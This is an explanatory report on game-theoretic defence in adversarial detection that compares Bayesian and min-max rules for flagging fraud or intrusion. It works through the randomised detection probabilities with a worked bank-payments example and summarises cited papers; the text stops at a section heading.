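# Min-max and Bayesian defence in adversarial detection: when to guarantee against the worst type of attacker

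## What must a defender decide when it cannot tell which attacker it faces?

Adversarial detection is the task of telling attacks from legitimate activity when attackers change their behaviour in response to the detector. Banks face it with fraudulent payments, mail providers with spam, and network administrators with intruders. Unlike the designer of an ordinary classifier, the designer of a fraud filter cannot assume that the thing to recognise will stay the same.

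The task gets harder when the defender does not know what kind of attacker it is up against. Someone who empties an account in one large transfer and someone who drains it in a burst of small ones leave different traces, and a rule that stops one may do nothing about the other. The defender can put odds on the kinds of attacker and choose the rule with the lowest expected cost, which is a Bayesian defence. Or it can set the odds aside and choose the rule whose cost against the worst kind of attacker is as low as possible, which is a min-max defence. (Some authors write minimax, maximin or robust for the same idea.)

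### Two costs and an opponent who adapts

A detection rule can go wrong by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a legitimate case as an attack. Flagging more cases trades the first error for the second, so the right amount of flagging depends on what each error costs. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, showed how strongly. They took 284,807 European card transactions from September 2013, replaced the recorded frauds with a modelled attacker who chooses how much to steal, and charged the bank a fraction of the amount each time it blocked a valid payment. With that fraction at 0.6%, the computed rule flagged payments of €700 about nine times in ten. At 7.4% it flagged them about one time in ten. The customers and the attacker were the same in both runs. (The model looked only at amounts,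 and they meant it as an illustration, so nobody should read the figures as advice to a bank.)

The detection probability of a case is the chance that the defender flags a case with those features. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, as in "nine times in ten". Why would a bank randomise when it could use a fixed cutoff?

The defender must choose a rule for classifying attackers, knowing that attackers will adapt to it. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how early spam filters worked well until spammers began to pad their messages with innocent words and break up incriminating ones with stray punctuation. When the filters' makers caught up, the spammers found new tricks. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, reduces the rule to a single threshold. An administrator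 counts an intruder's hits on a file server and must decide whether the intruder is a spy, who wants the files, or a spammer, whose random hits on that server act as background noise. Suppose the administrator treats anyone with $T$ or more hits as a spy. In most cases the spy's best reply is to stop just below $T$. But if the spy settles on $H$ hits, the administrator does best to set $T$ equal to $H$, which catches the spy with the fewest false alarms, and the spy then wants to go lower again. No fixed pair of numbers is stable, so both sides randomise, unless the spy loses so little from being detected that attacking as often as possible is still the best choice.

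A randomised rule is easy to run. As Roussillon and Loiseau point out, the defender can assign a detection probability to each kind of case, draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and flag the case if its probability is at least as large as the number drawn. The defender then flags a case with probability 0.3 three times in ten. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) proved for their model that both sides' expected payoffs depend on the defender's mixture of rules only through these probabilities, so the probabilities are enough to describe a defence. With ten yes-or-no features, the defender needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each possible case, instead of a mixture over $2^{1024}$ fixed rules.

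Many models are Stackelberg games, in which the defender commits to a rule and the attacker sees it before responding. If the rule is randomised, the attacker sees the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that attackers do not have perfect knowledge of the classifier, and they studied how an attacker could learn enough about one to get past it. The objection describes attackers fairly, but the defender's calculation is still useful, at least where the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. An attacker who knows less or responds badly gains at most what a fully informed one would, so the computed loss is, if anything, too high. The rule may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be against a weaker attacker.

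The order of moves also matters little to the defender. The attacker cannot affect the cost of false alarms, which depends on the rule and on legitimate users. Adding that cost to the attacker's payoff therefore leaves its preferences unchanged and makes the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game with randomised strategies, a player loses nothing by committing first. Roussillon and Loiseau use this argument to treat the same kind of rule as suitable for both the simultaneous game and the Stackelberg game.

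Rios Insua, Naveiro and Gallego (2020) argue in *Perspectives on Adversarial Classification* that the game-theoretic approach requires common knowledge that no real security setting provides. The cautious assumption about the attacker's information does not answer this objection, because the defender may not know what the attacker stands to gain.

### Attacker types, the prior and the base rate

Attacker types describe the defender's uncertainty about which attacker it faces. Each type is defined by what the attacker gains from each possible attack, both when the defender catches it and when it does not. A blocked spam message earns its sender nothing, whereas a malicious app, in an example from Dritsoula and colleagues, has already made money from advertisements and personal data by the time the store removes it. Two attackers with the same tools but different gains are different types because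 they will respond differently to the same rule.

The prior over types is the probability the defender gives to each type, *given that an attack happens*. The base rate is the share of all cases that are attacks. The base rate sets how much missed attacks weigh against false alarms, and the prior divides the weight of missed attacks among the types. In the card data above, the base rate was 0.00172, or fewer than two frauds per thousand payments, but we cannot tell from that number who the fraudsters were or what they wanted. A bank can often count its frauds fairly accurately from customers' complaints and still know little about the mix of types behind them.

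### The two objectives

Write $\pi(v)$ for the detection probability of a case with features $v$. Let $g_i(v)$ be what an attacker of type $i$ gains from attack $v$ if it gets through and $h_i(v)$ what it gains if the defender flags it. An attacker that responds as well as it can then gains

$$G_i(\pi)=\max_v\big[(1-\pi(v))\,g_i(v)+\pi(v)\,h_i(v)\big].$$

Let $F(\pi)$ be the expected false-alarm cost of a legitimate case and $r$ the base rate. If the defender loses what the attacker gains, its expected cost per case against type $i$ is

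$$L_i(\pi)=r\,G_i(\pi)+(1-r)\,F(\pi).$$

With prior probabilities $p_i$ on the types, the two objectives are

$$\text{Bayesian: }\ \min_\pi \sum_i p_i\,L_i(\pi)\qquad\qquad \text{min-max: }\ \min_\pi \max_i L_i(\pi).$$

With finitely many types and cases, a linear program solves either the Bayesian or the min-max problem. The false-alarm term is the same for every type, so the two objectives differ only in how they combine the gains $G_i$. The Bayesian defender averages them, while the min-max defender takes the largest. The min-max rule guarantees that the defender's loss will not exceed the value of the min-max problem, whichever type it faces. This bound also holds for every mixture of the types, since an average cannot exceed its largest term.

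The name "min-max" causes confusion here because both objectives contain a worst case. $G_i$ is already a maximum, since each attacker picks the attack that is best for itself and therefore worst for the defender. The Bayesian defence averages these worst cases over the types, while the min-max defence takes a further maximum over the types. In the central lemma of Roussillon and Loiseau, the defender at equilibrium maximises its minimum average payoff, and they call this strategy min-max. By the definitions above it is a Bayesian defence, because the minimum runs over the attacker's actions and the types enter through a prior-weighted sum. They add that the min-max property makes the strategy robust. This is true of robustness to how attackers behave, but the property gives no protection against a misspecified prior, one that differs from the true mix of attackers.

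The worst attack is usually a more plausible assumption than the worst type of attacker. Attackers look for the most profitable attack because they gain from finding it, but usually nothing makes all of a day's fraudsters the type that hurts the bank most, unless the detection rule itself changes who bothers to attack. A defender that plans for the worst type anyway does so because it distrusts the probabilities it assigns to the types, and whether that is a rational response has long been disputed.

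### Where the two ideas come from

The min-max objective comes from statistics. In a 1939 paper, Abraham Wald set out a general theory of decisions under uncertainty and proposed minimising the maximum risk as one way to solve such problems, where a rule's risk is its expected loss in a given state of the world (*Abraham Wald*, International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences, 2008). Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, also finds Bayes solutions in the same paper, though not always under that name, so the two objectives have appeared together from the start. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1949), Wald later proved that minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions, building the theory on theorems about zero-sum games between two players. The statistician's opponent in such a game is nature (*Statistical game*, Encyclopedia of Mathematics). Nature has no stake in the result,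 so there has been reason to doubt planning for the worst type since the method began.

The idea of types comes from economics. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, wanted to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs, such as two rival firms unsure of each other's costs. Modelling this directly leads to an endless regress, in which each firm has beliefs about the other's costs, beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. Harsanyi avoided the regress by treating each player as a draw from a population of different types. Each player knows its own type and the probabilities of the others' types, and maximises its expected payoff. He added that people may regard these subjective probabilities as their estimates of unknown long-run frequencies. This interpretation suits a fraud team, whose prior is an estimate of the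 real mix of attackers and can be wrong.

In 2004, the spam study by Dalvi and colleagues brought game theory to classification, but it did not distinguish types of attacker. Each side moved once and knew all of the other's parameters, an assumption Dalvi and colleagues thought unlikely to hold in practice. Dritsoula and colleagues let both sides adapt fully but still modelled only one strategic attacker, and warned that two or more types would change the game significantly. The 2021 model, the source of the notation above, handles several types by placing a prior over them.

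### The payments example

For example, on an ordinary day a bank receives 10,000 legitimate payments and 100 attacks, so the base rate of attacks is just under 1%. Each payment looks like a large transfer (A), a burst of small transfers (B), or an ordinary payment (C). The attackers are either thieves, who can send A or C, or burst attackers, who can send B or C. Each false alarm costs the bank 5. An attacker gains nothing from a flagged attack, and the bank loses whatever an attacker gains.

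| Payment looks like | Legitimate per day | Cost of flagging them all | Thief's gain if unflagged | Burst attacker's gain if unflagged | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: large transfer | 200 | 1,000 | 100 | – | $a$ |
| B: burst of small transfers | 400 | 2,000 | – | 50 | $b$ |
| C: ordinary | 9,400 | 47,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The bank never flags C. Flagging every ordinary payment would cost 47,000 and save at most 2,000, because each of the 100 attackers could take only 20 there. Flagging a fraction of them reduces the cost and the saving in proportion, so it would still cost more than it saves. Both types of attacker can therefore fall back on C and take 20, and the bank cannot tell from a fraud in C which type sent it.

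Let $q$ be the share of burst attackers among the 100, so the prior over types is $1-q$ for thieves and $q$ for burst attackers. If all the attackers are thieves, the day costs the bank

$$L_{\text{thief}}=1000a+2000b+100\max\{100(1-a),\,20\},$$

and if all are burst attackers,

$$L_{\text{burst}}=1000a+2000b+100\max\{50(1-b),\,20\}.$$

The Bayesian bank chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise $(1-q)L_{\text{thief}}+q\,L_{\text{burst}}$. The min-max bank minimises the larger of $L_{\text{thief}}$ and $L_{\text{burst}}$.

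Randomising can save the bank money. If it flags every A, thieves move to C and take 20 each, and the false alarms on A cost 1,000. If it flags nine in ten at random, a thief who sends A can expect only 10, so thieves still move to C, but the false alarms cost 900.

The example also shows how the base rate differs from the prior. Suppose there were 5 attacks a day instead of 100. Even if all 5 attackers were thieves and all succeeded, the bank would lose only 500, which is less than the false alarms from flagging A would cost. Flagging B would be even less worthwhile, so the bank should flag nothing, whatever $q$ is. At 100 attacks a day, flagging is worthwhile, and what to flag depends on $q$ or on how the bank deals with not knowing it.

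Two rules might both flag A with probability 0.7, while one never flags B and the other flags it half the time. Against either rule, thieves do best to send A, for an expected payoff of 30, and burst attackers do best to send B.

| Rule | False alarms | All thieves | All burst attackers | Expected cost at $q=0.2$ | Cost against worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a=0.7,\ b=0$ | 700 | 3,700 | 5,700 | 4,100 | 5,700 |
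| $a=0.7,\ b=0.5$ | 1,700 | 4,700 | 4,200 | 4,600 | 4,700 |

A bank that believes one attacker in five is a burst attacker should prefer the first rule, which costs 500 a day less in expectation, unless it cares more about the worst case, which the second rule lowers by 1,000. For each of these objectives, there is a better rule than either of the two.

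## How does a Bayesian defence choose what to flag?

In the payments example the bank has only two numbers to set, so it could find the best rule by trial and error. A filter with twenty yes-or-no features has more than a million to set. Roussillon and Loiseau found that a defender who faces $m$ attacker types has to choose only $m$ numbers, one per type, and a formula then gives every detection probability.

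### From a limit on gains to a detection probability

The gain $h_i(v)$ from a flagged attack can be negative, since a caught attacker may lose an account or a stolen card. We assume every attacker prefers not to be flagged, so the gain $g_i(v)$ from an unflagged attack is larger than $h_i(v)$.

Now suppose the defender decides that no attacker of type $i$ should be able to expect more than some amount $G_i$. For each attack $v$ this requires

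$$(1-\pi(v))\,g_i(v)+\pi(v)\,h_i(v)\le G_i,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \pi(v)\ \ge\ \frac{g_i(v)-G_i}{g_i(v)-h_i(v)}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the attack's gain exceeds the limit, and the denominator is the difference between the attacker's payoff from getting through and from getting caught. If an attack is worth 100 when it gets through and nothing when it's caught, a limit of 20 requires a detection probability of 0.8. If the attacker instead lost 60 when caught, a detection probability of 0.5 would be enough.

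The inequality has to hold for all types at once. Any flagging beyond that only adds false alarms, so the defender takes the smallest probability that satisfies every type's inequality:

$$\pi_G(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i \frac{g_i(v)-G_i}{g_i(v)-h_i(v)}\Big\}.$$

Legitimate users affect detection only through the choice of the limits $G_i$, because their behaviour does not appear in this formula. Two cases that are worth the same to every type of attacker get the same detection probability, even if honest customers produce one daily and the other once a year. A filter that scored cases by how likely they are to be fraud would treat them very differently.

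### One number per type

Let $P_0(v)$ be the share of legitimate cases with features $v$, and $c(v)$ the cost of a false alarm on such a case. If the defender sets limits $G=(G_1,\dots,G_m)$ and flags according to the formula, its expected cost per case is at most

$$C(G)=r\sum_i p_i\,G_i+(1-r)\sum_v P_0(v)\,c(v)\,\pi_G(v).$$

Higher limits let attackers take more and reduce the false alarms. The Bayesian defence is the $\pi_G$ whose limits minimise $C$.

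The defender can ignore rules that don't come from the formula, because some rule from the formula is always at least as good. Given any rule, the defender can work out what each type gains against it and put those gains into the formula as limits. The resulting rule holds every type to the same gains. Because it uses the smallest probabilities that do so, it flags no case more often than the original rule did.

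Since each type gains "at most" its limit, its actual gain can be lower. If two types have identical gains and the defender sets their limits at 10 and 30, both can gain only 10, but $C$ still counts 30 for the second. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that this doesn't distort the minimisation, because at the minimum each type gains exactly its limit.

With finitely many cases the problem is a linear program:

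$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\pi,\,G}\quad & r\sum_i p_i\,G_i+(1-r)\sum_v P_0(v)\,c(v)\,\pi(v)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & G_i\ \ge\ g_i(v)-\pi(v)\,[g_i(v)-h_i(v)]\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } v,\\ & 0\le \pi(v)\le 1\quad\text{for all } v.\end{aligned}$$

Minimising lowers each $G_i$ until it equals the value of the best attack available to that type. The payments example needs five variables (three probabilities and two limits) and four inequalities of the first kind. Anyone who copies the program should add the condition $\pi(v)\ge 0$, which the original omits. Without it the payments example has no minimum, because the bank could flag ordinary payments with a negative probability, and each unit of negative probability would cut false-alarm costs by 47,000 while adding only 2,000 in fraud.

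This program still has one variable per case, so it grows as fast as the number of feature combinations. For large problems, Roussillon and Loiseau replace the two sums in $C(G)$ with an average over a labelled sample and search only over the limits. They tested this on random games with four attacker types and 19 yes-or-no features, or 524,288 possible cases. Samples of 100 cases were enough to get very close to the lowest possible cost, although the search never reached the exact optimum. The sample has to record which type made each attack, so it also supplies the prior, and errors in the labels become errors in the prior.

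### Solving the payments example

Suppose one attacker in ten is a burst attacker, so $q=0.1$ and there are 90 thieves and 10 burst attackers in the day. Let $G_T$ be the limit for thieves and $G_B$ the limit for burst attackers. A caught attacker gains nothing, so the formula gives $a=1-G_T/100$ and $b=1-G_B/50$, as long as both limits are at least 20.

With no flagging, the limits are 100 and 50. From there, each reduction of 1 in $G_T$ saves the bank 90, because there are 90 thieves, and raises $a$ by 0.01, which costs 10 in false alarms. The net saving stays at 80 per step until $G_T$ reaches 20 and $a$ reaches 0.8.

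When $a$ reaches 0.8, a thief can expect 20 from a large transfer, the same as from an ordinary payment. Flagging A more often would only push thieves into C, where they would still take 20. To hold them below 20, the bank would also have to flag C, which is never worthwhile, so it raises $a$ no further.

For burst attackers, even the first reduction in $G_B$ costs more than it saves, because lowering $G_B$ by 1 saves 10 and costs 40 in false alarms on B. So the bank sets $b=0$ and lets each burst attacker keep 50.

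The day then costs 800 for 160 false alarms, 1,800 for the thieves and 500 for the burst attackers, which makes 3,100.

The bank leaves burst attackers alone because they are few, even though each of them now takes more than a thief does. Flagging B would limit each burst attacker to 20, but it would add 240 false alarms a day, costing 1,200 however many burst attackers there were. With ten of them, it would save only 300. In general, flagging A pays if there are more than 10 thieves a day, and flagging B pays if there are more than 40 burst attackers. With 100 attackers a day, it therefore pays to flag only B if fewer than 10 are thieves, both A and B if between 10 and 60 are, and only A if more than 60 are.

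| Share of burst attackers $q$ | $a$ | $b$ | False alarms per day | Each thief gains | Each burst attacker gains | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 160 | 20 | 50 | $2{,}800+3{,}000q$ |
| 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 4,000 |
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 240 | 100 | 20 | $11{,}200-8{,}000q$ |

Below 0.4 the bank guards only A, between 0.4 and 0.9 it guards both, and above 0.9 it guards only B. Within a regime the rule doesn't change with $q$ at all, so the bank needs to know only which of three bands the true share lies in. (At the boundaries it is indifferent. At $q=0.4$, for example, any $b$ from 0 to 0.6 costs the same.)

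The expected cost stays at or below 3,100 even if thieves split between A and C in some odd way or burst attackers carelessly send ordinary payments. Roussillon and Loiseau's "min-max" lemma guarantees this limit. The lemma holds the prior fixed, however, so the limit applies only if at least nine attackers in ten are thieves.

### One random threshold

The defender can apply one random draw to all cases at once. With $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$, a uniform draw $t$ between 0 and 1 then selects one of three fixed rules:

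- if $t$ is at most 0.6, flag both A and B;
- if $t$ lies between 0.6 and 0.8, flag only A;
- if $t$ is above 0.8, flag nothing.

The first rule comes up 60% of the time and the second 20%, so the bank flags A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, as intended. The construction works for any number of cases because the rules are nested, meaning that a higher draw can remove cases from the flagged set but never add any. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender can do equally well using only such rules.

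The attackers must not know the result of the draw. Suppose that at $q=0.1$ the bank draws once each morning and thieves find out the result with a small test purchase. On four days in five they learn that the bank flags A, so they send C and take 20. On the fifth day they send A and take 100. The average day then costs the bank 4,540, while flagging every A would cost 3,300. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) gives the general argument. If attackers see the current draw, the defender's expected result is a weighted average of the results of fixed rules, which can't be better than the best of them. The bank can avoid this by making a new draw for every payment, because a test purchase then reveals nothing about the next one.

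In some systems the defender can't redraw that often. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2021) studies industrial plants whose detector raises an alarm when sensor readings stray too far from what a model of the plant predicts. An attacker falsifies the readings, and its type is its goal, such as driving a tank to overpressure. The operator has a prior over the goals and picks the alarm threshold at random from a fixed list, using probabilities computed by a linear program. Changing the threshold means reconfiguring the system, so the operator keeps it for a whole period, and an attacker can finish its attack before the next change. The defence still works because the attacker can't learn the threshold from the sensor data. If plant staff leaked the current setting, the argument about visible draws would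 apply here too.

### The case of a single type

The 2021 model generalises the one in which Dritsoula and colleagues studied a single strategic attacker, and the formula makes it easy to see what changed. In the older model the attacker keeps its reward $R(v)$ even if the defender catches it, and then pays a fixed penalty $c_d$. So $g(v)=R(v)$ and $h(v)=R(v)-c_d$, and the formula becomes

$$\pi(v)=\frac{R(v)-G}{c_d}$$

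wherever this lies between 0 and 1. The detection probability rises in a straight line with the attacker's reward. The defender can therefore rank all cases by reward and randomise over a cutoff on that ranking. With $n$ possible cases there are $n+1$ such cutoffs to consider, against $2^n$ possible rules.

Dritsoula and colleagues also worked out how often to use each cutoff. If the possible rewards in increasing order are $r_1,r_2,\dots$, the cutoff at $r_i$ gets weight $(r_i-r_{i-1})/c_d$, except at the ends of the range. In their numerical example, the rewards go up in steps of 1 and the penalty $c_d$ is 120, so each cutoff away from the ends gets weight 1/120. They found it counterintuitive that the defender sometimes uses a rule that flags almost nothing, even when honest users hardly ever produce the cases that the rule lets through.

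With two attacker types, reward doesn't give a single ranking, because thieves value A most and burst attackers value B most. Neither type can send the one the other values most. The detection probability $\pi_G$ replaces reward as the basis for the ranking, and the uniform draw replaces the weights.

Dritsoula and colleagues found that, in equilibrium, the attacker imitates legitimate users, but only among the more rewarding attacks. When the defender flags a case with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, the attacker uses that case in proportion to how often legitimate users do. This is because the defender randomises only if flagging the case and ignoring it lead to the same expected loss, so attacks must be just frequent enough to offset the false alarms. Roussillon and Loiseau extend this condition to several types of attacker.

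In the payments example with $q=0.1$, ten thieves a day send A and the other 80 send C. If the bank flagged no A, those ten would take 100 each, a loss of 1,000, which is also the cost of flagging every A. If more than ten thieves sent A, the bank would want to flag every A, and if fewer did, it would want to flag none.

Dritsoula and colleagues used their model to examine the value of an additional feature. A network administrator first counts only how often a user opens a valuable server, then adds the proportion of the user's connection attempts that fail, which tends to be high for people scanning a network for weak points. The administrator does clearly better while the attacker doesn't know about the second feature. Once both sides know about it and adapt, the administrator still does better than with one feature, but most of the improvement is gone. Estimates of a new signal's value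 based on past frauds will therefore tend to be too high, because nobody was trying to evade the signal when those frauds took place.

### What the experiments found

In Roussillon and Loiseau's card-payment experiment, the probability of flagging a €700 payment fell steeply as false alarms became more expensive. The model had one attacker type, which gained the amount $x$ of an unflagged payment and nothing from a flagged one, so the probability of flagging a payment was $\pi(x)=1-G/x$ above the limit $G$ and 0 otherwise. When blocking a valid payment cost the bank 0.6% of its amount, the probability at €700 was 0.9, which corresponds to a limit of about €70. At 7.4%, the probability was 0.1 and the limit about €630. In each case, an attacker could expect to take about as much as the limit, and the bank never flagged smaller payments.

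The same formula explains where these limits come from. Write $\ell$ for the fraction of a valid payment that the bank loses by blocking it. A legitimate payment of $x$ above the limit has an expected false-alarm cost of $\ell x(1-G/x)=\ell(x-G)$, which falls by $\ell$ when the limit rises by one euro. The same euro costs the bank $r$ per case in extra fraud. The two balance when the share of legitimate payments above the limit equals

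$$\frac{r}{(1-r)\,\ell}.$$

With a base rate of 0.172%, this is about 29% of payments at $\ell=0.6\%$ and about 2.3% at $\ell=7.4\%$. If $\ell$ is below roughly 0.17%, the expression exceeds 1 and the bank should flag every payment. Roussillon and Loiseau saw this happen in a simulated version of the game with $\ell=0.1\%$.

The bank in this experiment was certain of the attacker's type, so the result illustrates the formula but doesn't test the prior. To test the prior, Roussillon and Loiseau built an artificial game with two types of attacker. An attack is a number from 0 to 100. If the attack gets through, the first type gains the number itself and the second gains 100 minus the number. Legitimate users produce numbers around 20, one case in five is an attack, and the defender loses 140 for every false alarm.

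The first run of the game included only the first type of attacker. When both types were equally likely, the first type did better than it had alone and moved to more rewarding attacks, because the defender had less reason to look for it. When the first type made up 95% of the attackers, its results fell back almost to what they had been alone, and the second type, now only 5%, moved to more rewarding attacks. In $C(G)$, a type's limit has weight $r\,p_i$, so the defender gains little by lowering the limit of a type with a small $p_i$.

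The second type also had an advantage because its favourite attacks lie among the low numbers, where most legitimate users are, so flagging them would catch many of those users too. Burst attackers have the same advantage, since 400 legitimate payments a day look like B and only 200 look like A. A Bayesian defence is most lenient towards a type that is rare and looks like ordinary customers. An attacker could try to exploit this, but whether the bank should worry depends on how far it trusts its estimate of $q$.

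### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

All of this assumes that the defender loses what the attacker gains. The results still hold if the ratio between the two is constant, because thieves who keep 30% of everything they steal rank their options as before. But suppose thieves keep only 30 of the 100 they take with a large transfer, because the goods are hard to resell, and 18 of the 20 they take with an ordinary payment. They now switch to C when $30(1-a)$ drops to 18, at $a=0.4$. The bank can halve its false alarms, and at $q=0.1$ the daily cost falls from 3,100 to 2,700.

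However, the bank's loss per thief now jumps at $a=0.4$, from 60 just below to 20 just above. A linear program can't represent this jump, because the loss depends on which attack the thief chooses as well as on how much the thief gains.

Security researchers call the general problem a Bayesian Stackelberg game. In *Playing Games for Security*, Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008) describe a patrol that commits to a randomised route while robbers of several types watch it and then choose a house. Each type has a prior probability, and both sides can have arbitrary payoffs. With such payoffs, committing first can be an advantage. In their introductory example, the leader, who commits first, gets 3 by committing to one action and 3.5 by committing to a coin toss between its two actions, compared with 2 if both sides move at once.

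A Bayesian defence is hard to compute. The program needs a yes-or-no variable for every attack of every type, marking whether it is that type's best reply. With ten attacks and five types there are 50 such variables and 100,000 possible combinations of replies. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the number of types grows. Harsanyi's transformation turns the game into an ordinary one with a single attacker, but that attacker has one action for every combination of replies. Paruchuri and colleagues introduced DOBSS, an algorithm that works on the types separately and solves one mixed-integer program. With two houses and fourteen types, DOBSS finished in under a tenth of a second, while two older methods needed about 1,000 seconds. With three houses, the older methods could not solve games with more than seven types in half an hour.

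DOBSS became the core of ARMOR, a system for scheduling security at Los Angeles International Airport. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the approach to networks of small generators and batteries that an operator runs as one plant. The operator commits to a detection strategy under a belief over attacker profiles, then adapts the strategy over time based on what it has detected.

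For fraud detection, the linear program is usually the better place to start. Banks know what frauds cost them much better than they know what thieves earn, and when the two amounts differ, the linear program errs towards flagging too much. In the resale example above, the rule with $a=0.8$ still costs 3,100, so using it would waste 400 a day on false alarms without exposing the bank to any extra fraud.

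### What the defender must know

To compute a Bayesian defence, the defender needs:

- the base rate, and how legitimate cases spread over the features;
- the cost of a false alarm on each kind of case;
- the list of attacker types, with what each gains from every attack, caught and uncaught;
- the prior over those types.

The spread of legitimate cases is usually the easiest input to estimate, because legitimate cases are plentiful. Roussillon and Loiseau use a labelled sample in place of the base rate, the spread of legitimate cases and the prior, but the defender still has to supply the gains and the false-alarm costs.

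Errors in the gains directly harm the defence. In the payments example, $a=0.8$ comes from the thief's 100 on A and 20 on C. If thieves could really take 30 from an ordinary payment, $a$ should be 0.7. An error in $q$ has no effect unless it moves the bank into another regime. Umsonst and colleagues suggest that an operator without data use a risk assessment, with the system's weak points as the types, the likelihood that someone exploits each as the prior, and the estimated damage as the gain. This is sensible, but the prior then depends on expert judgement, which the program treats as exact.

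The model also assumes that every attacker responds as well as it can. Scripts that always send the same attack violate this assumption, but Roussillon and Loiseau point out that the defender can account for them by adjusting the false-alarm costs. If a script sent five large transfers a day and stole 100 with each, flagging all of A would save 500, so its net cost would drop from 1,000 to 500.

A defender that doesn't know the attackers' gains may be able to learn them by watching, depending on what it can observe. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) call it "rather unreasonable in practice" to assume that the defender knows every type's payoffs, as earlier work on learning in these games had done. They proved that if the defender sees only which attack each opponent chose, then in some games the total loss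 of any learning method, compared with the best rule, grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to write down the payoffs. With 32-bit numbers, the loss is of the order of $2^{64}$. If the defender also learns each attacker's type afterwards, a method exists whose average extra loss per round shrinks towards zero. Whether a bank can learn the types depends on its investigators. A fraud that looks like A or B reveals its type, but an ordinary-looking one could have come from either. Under the Bayesian rule at $q=0.1$, 80 of the day's 100 frauds look ordinary.

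## What does a min-max defence guarantee?

A Bayesian bank that guards only large transfers learns little about its attackers, because most of the frauds it sees look ordinary. If its estimate of $q$ is wrong, it may take a long time to find out. A min-max defence doesn't need the estimate. It limits what the most harmful type can gain, which puts a ceiling on the bank's expected cost that holds for every mix of types.

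### From a prior to a single cap

In the Bayesian linear program, each type has its own limit $G_i$, and the prior sets the weight of each limit. Roussillon and Loiseau keep the prior throughout. The short step from their program to a min-max defence over types is this report's derivation, not theirs.

The min-max defender wants to minimise the largest of the $G_i$ plus the cost of false alarms. A linear program can do this with one new variable, a cap $g$ that has to be at least as large as every type's gain:

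$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\pi,\,g}\quad & r\,g+(1-r)\sum_v P_0(v)\,c(v)\,\pi(v)\\ \text{subject to}\quad & g\ \ge\ g_i(v)-\pi(v)\,[g_i(v)-h_i(v)]\quad\text{for all } i \text{ and } v,\\ & 0\le \pi(v)\le 1\quad\text{for all } v.\end{aligned}$$

The inequalities are the old ones with $g$ in place of each $G_i$, and the prior has dropped out of the objective. The detection formula changes in the same way:

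$$\pi_g(v)=\max\Big\{0,\ \max_i \frac{g_i(v)-g}{g_i(v)-h_i(v)}\Big\}.$$

So the defender has only one number to choose, $g$, however many types there are. The cost is convex in $g$, so a simple search over its range will find the minimum. The defender still needs a sample labelled to show which cases were attacks, but the labels no longer have to include which type made each one.

The result is the rule one would use against a single attacker who is free to play any type. The largest gain over all types is

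$$\max_i G_i(\pi)=\max_{i,\,v}\big[(1-\pi(v))\,g_i(v)+\pi(v)\,h_i(v)\big],$$

and an attacker who could choose both its type and its attack would gain exactly this. In the payments example, such an attacker could send A for 100, B for 50 or C for 20. The bank doesn't have to believe that anyone like this exists.

This equivalence depends on the number of attacks and the cost of false alarms being the same for every type. Suppose instead that the bank faces either 50 burst attackers or 100 thieves on a given day. The bank cares about the day's total loss, and 50 burst attackers who take 40 each cost it as much as 100 thieves who take 20 each. The min-max rule would hold each thief to 20 and each burst attacker to 40, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.2$, and would guarantee a total cost of at most 3,200. A rule that held both types to 20 would guarantee at most 4,000.

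### The payments example

With 100 attacks a day of either type, the bank can start with $g=100$, where it flags nothing, and lower the cap step by step. Each reduction of 1 lowers the worst-case fraud by 100. Between 100 and 50 the bank has to flag only A, so each reduction adds 10 in false alarms. Between 50 and 20 it has to flag B as well, so each reduction adds 50, which is still less than the 100 saved. Below 20 it would have to flag ordinary payments, and each further reduction would cost 2,400. The best cap is therefore $g=20$, which gives $a=0.8$ and $b=0.6$.

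Over the day, false alarms cost 800 on A and 1,200 on B, and fraud costs 2,000, for a total of 4,000. The total is the same for every value of $q$ because both types gain 20.

| Rule | $a$ | $b$ | False alarms per day | All thieves | All burst attackers | Expected cost at $q=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian for $q=0.1$ | 0.8 | 0 | 160 | 2,800 | 5,800 | 3,100 |
| Min-max | 0.8 | 0.6 | 400 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

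The two rules treat large transfers identically. The min-max bank also guards B, which the Bayesian bank decided was not worth doing for ten burst attackers. The min-max bank pays 900 a day more if the Bayesian bank's prior is right, but its worst-case cost is 1,800 lower.

The guarantee applies to the expected cost, so the cost on a particular day can be higher. If all 100 attackers are thieves and all of them send A, the bank expects to lose 2,000 to them. With a separate random draw for each payment, the standard deviation of that loss is 400. With one draw for the whole day, the bank has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 20% chance of losing 10,000, so the expected loss is the same.

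The guarantee also assumes the other inputs are correct. Each attack beyond the hundred adds 20 to the day's cost, and a type left off the list may take more than 20, so a defender has to decide which types to include.

### The best achievable cost for each mix

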